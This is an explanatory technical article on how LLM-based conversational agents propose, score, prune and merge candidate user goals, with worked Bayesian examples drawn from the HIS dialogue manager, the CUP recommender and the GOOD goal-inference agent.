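# How conversational agents add, keep and remove candidate user goals

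## What a list of candidate goals is and why an agent keeps one

A conversational agent is a program that exchanges messages with a person to help with a task, such as filling a shopping cart, directing a household robot or editing code. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to predict and produce more text. People rarely say everything they want in the first message, and often they have not decided yet. An agent can handle this by writing down several statements of what the person may want and revising them as the conversation goes on. Each statement is a *candidate goal*, which the agent treats as possible but not yet confirmed. The candidates it holds at a given turn make up its *goal list*.

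*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grocery agent as its running example. The user first asks to "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12", and adds "no dairy" after the agent asks a question. The table shows what an agent might have recorded after each message. The guesses in the last column are invented for illustration.

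| The user's message | What the user has asked for | Guesses about which cake |
|---|---|---|
| "buy cake ingredients" | cake ingredients | classic sponge; vegan cake; chocolate cake |
| "vanilla cake for 12" | vanilla cake; enough for 12 | classic vanilla sponge with buttercream; vegan vanilla cake; vanilla cake from a boxed mix |
| "no dairy" | vanilla cake; enough for 12; no dairy | the same three, but the sponge now looks doubtful |

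Between the first and second rows, the agent added new, more specific guesses, which is called *proposal*, and deleted the chocolate cake, which is called *pruning*. In the third row, the guesses stay the same but the agent's *belief* changes. Belief means the probabilities or scores the agent gives its candidates. It changes according to the *likelihood*, which is how probable the user's words would be if a given candidate were the true goal. For example, a user who wants a vegan cake is more likely to say "no dairy" than one who wants buttercream.

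### Rival readings and concurrent goals

The last two columns of the table are different kinds of list. The guesses about the cake are mutually exclusive because the user is going to bake only one, so evidence for the vegan cake is evidence against the sponge. The requests in the middle column are concurrent. The user wants vanilla, enough for 12 and no dairy, and these requests don't conflict.

Probabilities must sum to one only when the goals are rivals and the list covers every possibility. A probability of 0.54 for the vegan cake leaves 0.46 for everything else the user might be baking. Each concurrent goal needs a separate probability that the user has it. An agent can be 95 percent sure that the user wants no dairy and 90 percent sure about the twelve guests, even though these probabilities sum to 1.85. If the agent made the probabilities of concurrent goals sum to one, a request for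 candles would make it less sure that the user wanted flour. The opposite mistake is more expensive, because an agent that treats rival cakes as concurrent goals buys the ingredients for all three.

The same distinction arises in *plan recognition*, the older field that studies how to infer what someone is trying to do from their actions. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) gives each top-level goal its own variable, because a person may be pursuing several at once, and links the variables so that one goal can make another more or less probable. For example, a user who wants a vegan cake almost certainly wants no dairy. Recent work on LLM agents often leaves out the probabilities. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) represent a task as a finite set of goals that the user can edit. The user can *add* a goal, *delete* one, or *replace*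 one with another, such as vanilla with lemon.

The two kinds can also be nested. A *goal set* combines several concurrent goals into one hypothesis about everything the user wants, and different goal sets are rival hypotheses. Ten optional wishes already allow 1,024 sets, so an agent that works this way can hold only a small selection of them.

### One update, worked through

For rivals, the standard way to revise a belief is Bayes' rule. Suppose the list holds candidates $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and the user then says $u$. The new probability of candidate $g_i$ is

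$$P(g_i \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g_i)\,P(g_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(u \mid g_j)\,P(g_j)}$$

Here $P(g_i)$ is the *prior*, the probability before the user spoke, and $P(u \mid g_i)$ is the likelihood. The result on the left is the *posterior*. The denominator adds up the products for the whole list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one. With made-up numbers for the message "no dairy":

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of "no dairy" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
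|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic sponge with buttercream | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| Vegan cake | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.54 |
| Boxed mix | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.092 | 1.00 |

Two words have made the most likely goal an unlikely one. The likelihoods do not sum to one, and need not, because each concerns a different imagined user. The agent deliberately leaves the sponge a little probability, because some people make buttercream with margarine. If the agent had set that likelihood to zero, the product would be zero and would stay zero whatever the user said later.

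If the priors are equal, they cancel, and the posteriors are the likelihoods rescaled to sum to 1. *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) gives an example with equal priors, in which an observer watches an agent act and weighs three possible goals. The posteriors are 0.001, 0.524 and 0.475. The first goal is almost ruled out and the other two are nearly equally likely, so an assistant in this situation would have good reason to ask the user which of the two they want.

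Sometimes the agent can act without knowing which candidate goal is true. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) defines *expected utility* in the usual way, as the sum over all candidates of each one's probability times the value of the action if that candidate is true. Suppose an item is worth 1 if it suits the cake the user has in mind and 0 if it does not. Oat milk suits all three cakes, so its expected utility is 1. Eggs suit only the sponge and the boxed mix, so their expected utility is 0.13 + 0.33 = 0.46. The agent can put the oat milk in the cart now and ask about the eggs.

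Bayes' rule only updates the probabilities of goals already on the list, so it cannot show that the right goal is missing. If the user wants dairy-free cupcakes and the list contains only three other cakes, those three still share all the probability. An agent therefore needs to propose new goals as well as update existing ones. Some agents also keep a *placeholder goal*, a permanent entry that means "none of the listed goals".

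### Why an entry leaves the list

Agents remove entries for several unrelated reasons, and the reason matters later, because it determines what should bring the entry back.

| Reason | In the cake conversation | What would bring the entry back |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | "chocolate cake", once the user says vanilla | the user has a change of mind |
| Withdrawn | "candles", after "forget the candles" | the user asks for them again |
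| Achieved | "add flour", once the flour is in the cart | somebody takes the flour out |
| Unlikely | "wedding cake", which nothing rules out or supports | new evidence, such as a question about tiers |
| Duplicate | "serves a dozen" next to "enough for 12" | nothing, since its twin remains |
| Unsafe | "almond sponge" for a user with a nut allergy | the agent learns that there is no allergy |

A candidate goal that the user's answers contradict was never the user's goal, unlike one the user held and later withdrew. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks a user questions to find out which of many hypotheses is true. It rejects any hypothesis under which an answer already given would have a likelihood below a fixed threshold. It then removes duplicates, gives the remaining hypotheses equal probability, and keeps them for the next turn. A strict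 threshold keeps the candidates consistent with the conversation, but it also rejects true ones when the model misjudges a likelihood.

An agent removes goals that are merely unlikely mostly to save computation. The method in *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* has to compute a plan for every candidate goal, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

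Achieving a goal doesn't always remove it for good. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an older work on programming languages for agents, a goal stops being a goal once the agent believes it has been achieved, and becomes one again if the agent gives up that belief. The progress tracker in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly keeps a goal marked as completed unless the conversation clearly shows that something undid it.

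The goal "no dairy" is never finished, unlike "add flour", which is finished when the flour is in the cart. An empty cart already satisfies "no dairy", so an agent that removes every satisfied goal would delete it in the turn in which the user stated it, and could add butter two turns later. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the standard names for these two kinds of goal: an *achievement goal*, which the agent discards on success, and a *maintenance goal*, a condition that it must preserve over time, like the temperature range of a thermostat. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) divides maintenance goals into those that an agent restores after a violation (a robot refuels when its tank runs low) and those whose violation it must prevent. Taking butter back out of the cart is good enough until checkout, after which only prevention would have helped.

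One remedy is to store such conditions separately from intents. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that keeps separate records for intents and constraints. An intent can be active, pending, completed or blocked. A constraint can be satisfied, unsatisfied or violated, but never completed. When new facts violate a constraint, the system blocks the intent that depends on it.

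### Keeping no list at all

An agent can work without a list of candidate goals by keeping the transcript and having the model reread it at each turn before choosing what to do. Ma and colleagues built such an agent, the *Full Context Baseline*, to compare with their list-keeping method, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue). This approach keeps every detail the user gave. If a user writes "no dairy, my sister gets ill from it", a list entry that reads "no dairy" omits the sister's illness, which hints that even a trace of milk powder in the sprinkles matters. Without a list, the agent also can't remove the wrong goal, and it makes fewer model calls because it doesn't propose and score candidates.

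A model can have a sentence in its context and still not act on it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn to each of 15 models. Average performance was 90 percent when the models got the whole instruction at once and 65 percent when they got it in pieces, and it dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models filled gaps with assumptions, offered finished answers too early and then relied on those answers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, one of the researchers behind GOOD, similarly says in Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* that AI systems "jump to conclusions about what you want and then follow through."

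Those results came from 2025 models, but newer models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that all eight of the newer models they tested did worse when the user revised the request partway through. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), LLMs can update beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way but get worse at it as an interaction goes on. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes answers that still reflect the model's earlier interpretation after a short, recent and explicit correction.

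It is less clear whether a list solves the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes most of the loss to a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them, and recovers much of it by rewriting the user's input, with no list of rival goals. The best evidence for lists comes from Choudhury and colleagues, who had models play 20 Questions. With 100 animals to guess from, GPT-4o succeeded 45 percent of the time when it read the history and asked its next question. It succeeded 93 percent of the time with a list of candidates filtered against the earlier answers and a rule for picking the most informative question. When the researchers kept the rule but removed the filter, so that the candidates came straight from the model's reading of the history, success fell to 25 percent, well below the result with no list.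 (On celebrities, the unfiltered version did slightly better than plain prompting, 52 percent against 45.) An agent can therefore do worse with a list than without one if it doesn't check the entries against what the user has said. The game is also easier than a real conversation, because the animal never changes and most questions have a clear answer, while someone shopping for a cake may change their mind or give vague answers.

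There is less evidence for concurrent goals. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an explicit record of the user's current requirements raised one model's mean score from 0.367 to 0.467, compared with 0.778 when the final request arrived in a single message. The experiment could not show that this record was better than a plain recap using the same amount of compute. The results are therefore decent evidence for restating what the user currently wants, but weak evidence for any particular format.

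### Assistance games

Much of the theory behind goal lists comes from the *assistance game*, a mathematical model with two players, a human and an agent. The human's goal determines both players' rewards, but only the human knows that goal. The agent therefore has to infer it from what the human says and does, and act sensibly in the meantime. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the version that Ma and colleagues build on.

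The likelihood is harder to determine here than the cake table suggests. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that it depends on the human's whole way of behaving, not just on the observed action. A user who expects the agent to ask about allergies may not mention dairy, so their silence is poor evidence that butter is fine. The same silence would be strong evidence if the user volunteered everything.

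The size of the list is the other difficulty. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that only a few earlier studies had solved small assistance games, with around ten or fewer possible goals each, and moves to a building task with about $10^{400}$, far too many to list. In the *open-universe* assistance game of Ma and colleagues, the human has a set of goals whose number and content can change from turn to turn, and the reward is the number of active goals that are satisfied. The older formulation requires someone to define the space of possible goals before the conversation starts.

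## Systems that start from a known set of goals

A tourist database or a shop's catalogue fixes what a user can ask for before the conversation begins. An agent that works from such a list never has to propose a goal, because the true goal is on the list from the first turn. It only has to update probabilities and decide which goals to prune, though it can still lose the right goal by pruning it. Researchers on spoken dialogue studied this problem in the 2000s, when poor speech recognition made it risky to rule anything out. Some recent LLM agents rule a goal out after a single answer.

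### Partitions in the Hidden Information State model

The Hidden Information State (HIS) dialogue manager, built at Cambridge University, answered spoken requests for hotels, bars and restaurants in a fictitious town. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues described it in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* (2007). The main difficulty was speech recognition errors. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports word error rates of 15 to 30 percent in places such as cars and public spaces. The speech recogniser therefore passed on an *N-best list* of several guesses at what the caller had said, each with a probability. A *null act* stood for anything the caller might have said that was not on the list.

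In HIS a goal is the specific venue the caller has in mind, so only one candidate can be correct. There are too many combinations of type, area, food and price to score one by one in real time, so HIS groups them into *partitions*, each made up of candidate goals that the conversation has not yet distinguished. A partition differs from a goal set, whose members the user wants all at once. The conversation starts with one partition that holds every goal and has a belief of 1. When "bar" appears in the N-best list, the program splits that partition into bars and everything else, and divides its probability according to fixed priors. Young and colleagues give bars 0.4 and restaurants 0.3. They call this step *belief refinement*, because it only divides existing probability.

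The evidence comes in afterwards. Leaving out the record of earlier turns, the update for a partition $p$ is

$$b'(p) = k \, b(p) \sum_{u} P(o \mid u)\, P(u \mid p)$$

Here $b(p)$ is the belief after splitting, and $u$ runs over the guesses in the N-best list and the null act. $P(o \mid u)$ is the recogniser's score for that guess, $P(u \mid p)$ is the likelihood, and $k$ makes the results sum to one. The update is Bayes' rule again, with a sum over $u$ because the user's words are uncertain.

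In a made-up example, the recogniser returns "restaurant" with a score of 0.6, "bar" with 0.3 and the null act with 0.1. As in the 2007 design, $P(u \mid p)$ is 1 if the words fit the partition and 0 if they don't. The null act could be anything, so in this example it fits every partition.

| Partition | Share after splitting | Scores that fit | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.30 | 0.6 + 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.525 |
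| Bars | 0.40 | 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.400 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.40 | 1.000 |

The recogniser scored "restaurant" twice as high as "bar", but bars stay close behind restaurants because they had the larger prior. Keeping the second-best reading lets HIS recover from errors without a specially programmed recovery routine. In a sample dialogue from Young and colleagues, a caller asks for a restaurant and HIS replies, "You want a hotel?" The caller repeats the request, and each repetition moves some belief from hotels to restaurants. By the seventh turn, HIS is recommending a Russian restaurant.

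In *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008) had 36 people hold 432 conversations at three noise levels, using two versions of HIS and two versions of a rival system that tracked a single interpretation. About a quarter of the meaning units that reached the dialogue manager were wrong. The trained version of HIS did significantly better than the rival system, even though the rival's developers had already put considerable effort into optimising it. Young, Gašić and Keizer (2010) also use simulations and a live trial to support the approach.

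### Merging a partition and deleting it

The number of partitions can double with every new distinction. *Incremental Partition Recombination for Efficient Tracking of Multiple Dialog States* (Williams, 2010) gives the example of a phone directory whose speech recogniser returns "jacob" (a first name), "jacobs" (a surname) and "jackson" (a city). A caller's goal may match any combination of the three, including none, so one partition becomes eight. In *Effective Handling of Dialogue State in the Hidden Information State POMDP-based Dialogue Manager*, Gašić and Young measured the effect of this growth in 3,000 simulated conversations with heavy noise. A belief update took 0.03 seconds at first and more than a second in the longest conversations, long enough to use up all the time allowed for a reply.

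According to Gašić and colleagues, the early HIS system pruned partitions with very low probability. Merging came from related work by Williams, whose method takes the least likely partition with no child partitions, adds its belief to that of the partition it was split from, and drops the distinction between them.

The next turns of the restaurant example show the difference. The recogniser now gives "Chinese food" a score of 0.9 and the null act 0.1, and a fifth of the town's restaurants are Chinese. There are now four partitions. If the program has room for only three, it removes the one for bars. But the recogniser was wrong both times, and the caller has wanted a bar from the start. On the next turn the caller says "a bar", and the recogniser gives it a score of 0.9.

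| Partition | All four kept | Bars merged | Bars deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurants | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Other restaurants | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Bars | 0.21 | (in the row below) | gone |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.24, now including bars | 0.05 |
| **Belief in bars after "a bar"** | **0.72** | **0.62** | **0** |

Deleting a partition immediately distorts the system's beliefs. The belief in Chinese restaurants rises from 0.54 to 0.68, although the caller has said nothing new, because HIS redistributes the deleted partition's probability among the remaining ones. The loss is also permanent, because the last partition is still described as "neither a restaurant nor a bar" and no later split can produce a bar from it. When the caller says "a bar", no partition matches, and HIS still favours Chinese restaurants at 0.68. Merging changes the description to "not a restaurant", so the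 program can split bars off again when the caller mentions them.

Merging preserves the group's total belief but loses how it was divided among the members. When bars split off again, they get their prior share of the 0.24, which is 0.14 rather than the 0.21 they had before. The loss can be much worse. In an example from Williams, "Jason Wilson" has a belief of 0.3708 and merges with a group of other Jasons at 0.0072, which correctly gives the merged group 0.3780. However, Jason Wilson accounts for only a fortieth of that group's prior, so if the caller mentioned Wilson again, the new partition would start with about 0.009. That belief could still grow, which it couldn't do from zero, but merging protects rare goals poorly and common ones fairly well.

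Henderson and Lemon (2008), in *Mixture Model POMDPs for Efficient Handling of Uncertainty in Dialogue Management*, had already argued that a program should pass a pruned hypothesis's probability to similar or less specific hypotheses instead of rescaling the probabilities of those that remain. Their own system moved that probability to a "null" state, an early placeholder goal that meant the system knew nothing and that it never pruned.

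Merging one partition at a time can also lose a likely value whose belief is spread across many partitions. If "Italian" appears in ten partitions with a belief of 0.05 each, its total belief is 0.5, but each partition looks unlikely enough to merge. Gašić and Young therefore add up the belief for each value across all partitions and remove the least likely value everywhere, moving its probability to the matching partitions without it. With at most 300 partitions, this method earned a higher average reward than merging with the parent, and the difference was statistically significant in heavy noise.

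Gašić and Young also varied the limit on the number of partitions. Three partitions were far too few to describe what the caller wanted. Limits between 30 and 300 mostly made no significant difference when the simulated caller kept to one goal. When the caller sometimes changed goals after an offer, the system with 30 partitions performed better at high error rates than those with more. HIS assumes that the goal never changes, so old evidence counts against a new goal indefinitely, and Gašić and Young think pruning helped by discarding some of that evidence.

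### Dividing a candidate set with questions

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a closed list, but its agent treats contradicted goals much more harshly. The agent, CUP (Conversation Uncertainty-aware Planning), recommends products and films. For each conversation, the researchers gave it a *candidate set* of 300 items, made up of the one the user wanted and 299 similar ones. CUP has five turns to find the right item.

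The system tested by Ling and colleagues sets the first probabilities by comparing the text of each item with the conversation so far. These probabilities differ very little, so nearly all the narrowing has to come from questions. An item with a similarity score of 0.6 starts with only 1.35 times the probability of an item with a score of 0.3. When Ling and colleagues made all 300 items equally likely at the start, the success rate fell by five points at most.

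An LLM proposes a question about each attribute, such as brand or genre, with two to four possible answers that divide the remaining items into roughly equal groups. CUP scores every question by its *expected information gain*:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(b) - \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, H(b \mid o)$$

$H(b)$ is the *entropy* of the belief, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The sum is the average entropy that remains after the user gives answer $o$ to question $a$. Eight equally likely films have an entropy of 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four always leaves 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. A question that separates one film from the other seven gains only 0.54 bits, because the answer usually rules out just that one film.

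The question that gains the most information now may leave a group of candidates that no later question can divide. CUP therefore looks several turns ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that tries out many possible continuations and favours the promising ones. It simulates 50 continuations per turn and looks up the simulated answers in the catalogue, so the search needs no LLM calls. A correct recommendation adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 0.5, and every turn subtracts 0.1. Information gained adds a small bonus.

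After the real answer, CUP removes every item that contradicts it:

$$b_{t+1}(c) \propto \begin{cases} b_t(c)\cdot \text{sim}(c, h_{t+1}) & \text{if } c \text{ fits the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The factor $\text{sim}(c, h_{t+1})$ is the similarity between item $c$ and the updated conversation. CUP then commits to a recommendation if the top item has a probability of at least 0.8 and the entropy is below half its maximum. It also commits when two or fewer items remain or when it reaches the fifth turn, and the tree search can lead it to commit earlier. If the top item's probability is below 0.8, an LLM rereads the conversation and picks from the remaining items.

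Hard elimination is appealing because it can narrow the candidates within the turn limit. If each question has four equally likely answers, four questions cut 300 items to 75, 19, 5 and then about one, leaving the fifth turn for the recommendation.

Ling and colleagues tested CUP on 1,970 conversations about beauty products, fashion and home goods, and on 98 about films. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with the right item when Qwen3-4B, a small open model, handled the language tasks. BED-LLM is the question-asking system of Choudhury and colleagues, and MISQ-HF is another planner designed to reduce uncertainty.

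| Method | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 37.1 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| BED-LLM | 55.6 | 51.8 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| MISQ-HF | 63.2 | 56.4 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| CUP, actions chosen at random | 53.4 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
| CUP, looking one step ahead | 65.2 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| CUP, searching without information gain | 72.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 81.6 |
| CUP, complete | 82.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |

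The complete system took about four turns on average, roughly as many as plain prompting. Even the version that acted at random beat plain prompting by 13 to 19 points, which suggests that keeping a filtered list helps considerably without any careful choice of questions. Looking ahead adds more than the information score does, and the two work best together. Results with two other small models were similar. None of the three models had more than about eight billion parameters, so the gap over plain prompting may be smaller for a frontier model, which can keep better track of a conversation on its own.

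The user in these tests was also an LLM. Whenever CUP asked a question, the researchers' prompt told the simulated user which option was correct and asked it to reply naturally. Real shoppers sometimes misread options, have no preference between them, or want something that the catalogue has filed under the wrong heading. The experiment therefore tested hard elimination under the conditions where it is least likely to remove what the user wants.

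### The chance that the true goal survives

Let $e$ be the probability that an answer, as the system records it, contradicts the user's true goal. If errors are independent and each one eliminates the goal for good, the chance that the goal is still on the list after $k$ answers is

$$S(k) = (1-e)^k$$

| Answers | $e$ = 2% | $e$ = 5% | $e$ = 10% | $e$ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
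| 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The system can't recommend an item that it has eliminated, so these figures are also the highest success rates it can reach. Every question lowers that limit, even a well-chosen one. CUP succeeded 82 percent of the time on beauty products after about three questions, so no more than roughly 6 percent of the answers can have eliminated the right item. If the error rate had been about 25 percent, as in the HIS trial, CUP could have succeeded at most 42 percent of the time after three questions, however well it planned.

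Williams's results fit the formula closely. He simulated 1,000 calls to a directory of 300,000 staff in which the system asked for a first name, surname, city and state. The recogniser's top guess was right 70 percent of the time, so the formula gives $0.7^4 = 0.24$ for four answers. A system that used only the top guess found the right person in about 24 percent of calls. The correct answer was somewhere on the N-best list 85 percent of the time, which gives $0.85^4 = 0.52$, and a system that read far down the list reached about 50 percent. With 50 guesses per answer, keeping more partitions raised accuracy only from 43 to 44 percent.

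The agent can instead lower the probability of a contradicted goal without making it zero. If a question has $m$ possible answers, the agent can multiply the probabilities of goals that fit the user's answer by $1-e$ and those of the others by $e/(m-1)$, which assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. With four options and $e$ at 10 percent, one contradiction cuts a goal's probability by a factor of 27 relative to a goal that fits. The later HIS system similarly gave a mismatch a low probability instead of the original zero.

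Down-weighting keeps the true goal available, but the agent needs more turns to find it. Suppose CUP asked four questions with four equally likely answers and kept every item that contradicted at most one answer. At an error rate of 10 percent, the true item would remain 95 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent under strict filtering, but about 15 wrong items would remain too, instead of about one. If one of the four answers was wrong, the true item would be 27 times less likely than a wrong item that fitted all four. The agent would need one more correct answer that separated the two items to make them equally likely and another to put the true item ahead, and a five-turn limit leaves no room for either.

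CUP can recommend the wrong item even when every answer is right and the target is still on the list. In a failed conversation that Ling and colleagues describe, the target rose from 73rd of 300 to 11th of 53, 6th of 11 and finally 3rd of 6, and CUP then recommended one of the other five. CUP can recover from a wrong recommendation if the user can reject it and the target is still on the list. But if CUP has eliminated the target, it can only offer other wrong items, because unlike some of the robot systems, it has no step that refills the list. Ling and colleagues suggest replacing the catalogue with goals that an LLM generates, but they have not tested this.

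## The first GOOD agent: a list scored by role-play

In GOOD, an LLM writes the candidate goals during the conversation, so the agent doesn't need a catalogue and its list can include wishes that no designer thought of. Each goal is an ordinary sentence, such as "I want cocoa". Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They released this version in October 2024, and it became Rachel Ma's master's thesis at MIT in February 2025.

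Earlier Bayesian methods often described goals as points on a map or as weights on features of a reward, and they needed a formula for the likelihood. The usual formula assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Designers can apply this formula when someone walks towards a door, because they can calculate how much each step helps, but the reward a person gets from saying "I'd like something sweet" is much harder to calculate. GOOD uses an LLM both to propose the goals and to estimate how probable the user's words would be under each one.

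### One round of the loop

The list starts with a single entry, the placeholder goal, which Ma and colleagues call "Unspecified". Each round then has six steps:

1. **Converse.** An LLM asks the user one open-ended question, and the user replies.
2. **Score.** The agent works out how likely that reply would be under each entry on the list.
3. **Add, if needed.** If the placeholder has the highest likelihood, an LLM proposes new goals.
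4. **Remove.** The agent drops goals that look unlikely, irrelevant or unsafe.
5. **Score again.** The agent repeats the scoring on the revised list.
6. **Act.** An LLM picks actions that serve the *k* most likely goals, where *k* is a number fixed in advance, and checks whether the task is finished.

The conversation ends when the task is complete or after 20 rounds. In the first round the placeholder is the only entry, so the agent always proposes goals after the user's first reply. After that, it proposes goals only when the placeholder wins again, but it checks for goals to remove every round. Both rules save money because each entry needs its own query to the model twice a round, so a list of ten requires 20 scoring queries before the agent does anything.

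The goal list does not influence the question in step 1, because the prompt for writing that question contains the task, the transcript and the current state of the cart or room, but none of the candidates. CUP, the shopping agent of Ling and colleagues, puts most of its effort into choosing questions that divide its candidates. GOOD instead asks an open-ended question and tries to learn what it can from the answer.

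### Role-play as a likelihood

To score a goal $g$, the agent tells an LLM that it is answering a robot's questions and that its true goal is $g$. The prompt continues with the transcript, the latest question and the reply that the user actually gave. The model doesn't write a reply of its own. The agent reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the user's reply (a token is a word or part of a word) and adds up the logarithms:

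$$\ell(g) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(u_j \mid g, t, q, u_1, \dots, u_{j-1})$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the tokens of the reply, $t$ is the transcript and $q$ is the question. The log-likelihoods are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable reply. If the scores for two goals differ by 1, the reply is about 2.7 times as likely under the goal with the higher score. Long replies get lower scores than short ones, but this doesn't favour any goal, because the agent scores the same reply under each one.

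The agent then turns the scores into shares that sum to one over the goal list $G$:

$$\text{share}(g) = \frac{e^{\ell(g)}}{\sum_{\hat{g} \in G} e^{\ell(\hat{g})}}$$

Ma and colleagues call this fraction the likelihood, $P(u \mid g)$, although it is really the posterior for equal priors. The mislabeling doesn't affect the ranking, because every goal's score is divided by the same denominator. That denominator would also cancel if the agent put the fraction into Bayes' rule.

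The equal priors matter more, because the agent applies them afresh in every round. The pseudocode gives the scoring step the list, the question, the reply and the transcript, but not the probabilities from the round before. Suppose a user says "I'd like something sweet" and then, when the agent asks how soon, says "in ten minutes". With made-up log-likelihoods:

| Candidate | "something sweet" | "in ten minutes" | Sum |
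|---|---|---|---|
| I want cocoa | -8 | -9 | -17 |
| I want noodles | -14 | -8.5 | -22.5 |

GOOD scores goals using only the latest reply, so it now ranks noodles first, with a share of 0.62. An agent that carried its belief forward would add the two columns and still rate cocoa about 245 times as likely as noodles.

Including the transcript in the prompt doesn't solve this. The model can use the earlier reply to predict the later one, but the earlier reply no longer counts as evidence for or against a goal. The transcript can also make the goals harder to tell apart. Once it contains "no dairy", a request for oat milk is easy to predict whichever cake the prompt gives as the goal.

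Forgetting does help when users change their minds. In the HIS system, old evidence counted against a new goal indefinitely, and GOOD avoids that. Between rounds, it keeps only the transcript, the list and a count of how often each entry has come last.

The method also depends on how well the model predicts what real people say. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured this for several models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, the small open model that GOOD used for scoring. Each model predicted users' messages in 8,011 real conversations, with and without a short summary of what the user was trying to do. The paper reports *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column converts these figures into the average rise in log-likelihood for a ten-token message when the model is given the summary.

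| Model | Perplexity without intent | Perplexity with intent | Rise for ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 36.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 35.0 | 20.8 | 5.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 14.9 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

This rise is small for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and GOOD relies on it when comparing the user's true goal with the placeholder. A specific goal might produce a larger rise, because the summaries were deliberately vague and, in later turns, the transcript already shows much of what the user wants. But with an average margin of about 1, small errors in the model's estimates could easily put the wrong entry first.

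A bigger assistant model wouldn't necessarily help, since the 1B model gained far more from knowing the intent than the 8B model did. Naous and colleagues think that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating users, who write briefly, untidily and a little at a time. UserLM-8b, which they trained on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations, would probably be a better scorer for GOOD.

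### The placeholder as a trigger

Because the shares sum to one, they can't show that the right goal is missing from the list. To detect that, the agent also needs a score for the same reply coming from a user whose goal is unknown. The agent gets this score for the placeholder by using the role-play prompt without stating a goal.

The table uses the candidates and replies from an example in the thesis, with invented log-likelihoods.

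| Entry | "something sweet": log-likelihood | Share | "something refreshing": log-likelihood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want cocoa | -8 | 0.88 | -15 | 0.05 |
| I want noodles | -14 | 0.002 | -15.5 | 0.03 |
| Unspecified | -10 | 0.12 | -12 | 0.93 |

After "something sweet", cocoa wins and the agent leaves the list as it is, apart from any removals. After "something refreshing", the placeholder wins, although cocoa would have a share of 0.62 if noodles were the only other entry. The agent therefore asks an LLM for new goals. If the LLM proposes "I want iced lemonade" and this entry scores -9 in the second round of scoring, its share is 0.95, and the agent can act on it without waiting for another reply.

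Ideally, the placeholder's likelihood would be an average over everything people might want, weighted by how common each wish is. A listed goal would then score higher than the placeholder only if the reply was evidence for it, meaning that the reply was more likely from someone with that goal than from people in general. In the table, "something sweet" is about seven times as likely from a person who wants cocoa as from a person whose goal is unknown. In practice, the LLM estimates how a person with no stated goal would talk, and the result may be quite different from that average.

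Even an ideal placeholder would fail to detect some missing goals, because it only detects replies that no entry explains well. A user who wants mango sorbet might also say "something sweet". Cocoa would win, the agent wouldn't propose anything, and sorbet would stay off the list until the user said something that cocoa couldn't explain. The placeholder could also trigger unnecessary proposals. A reply such as "yes, that's fine" is about equally likely from any user, so the placeholder might win by a tiny margin.

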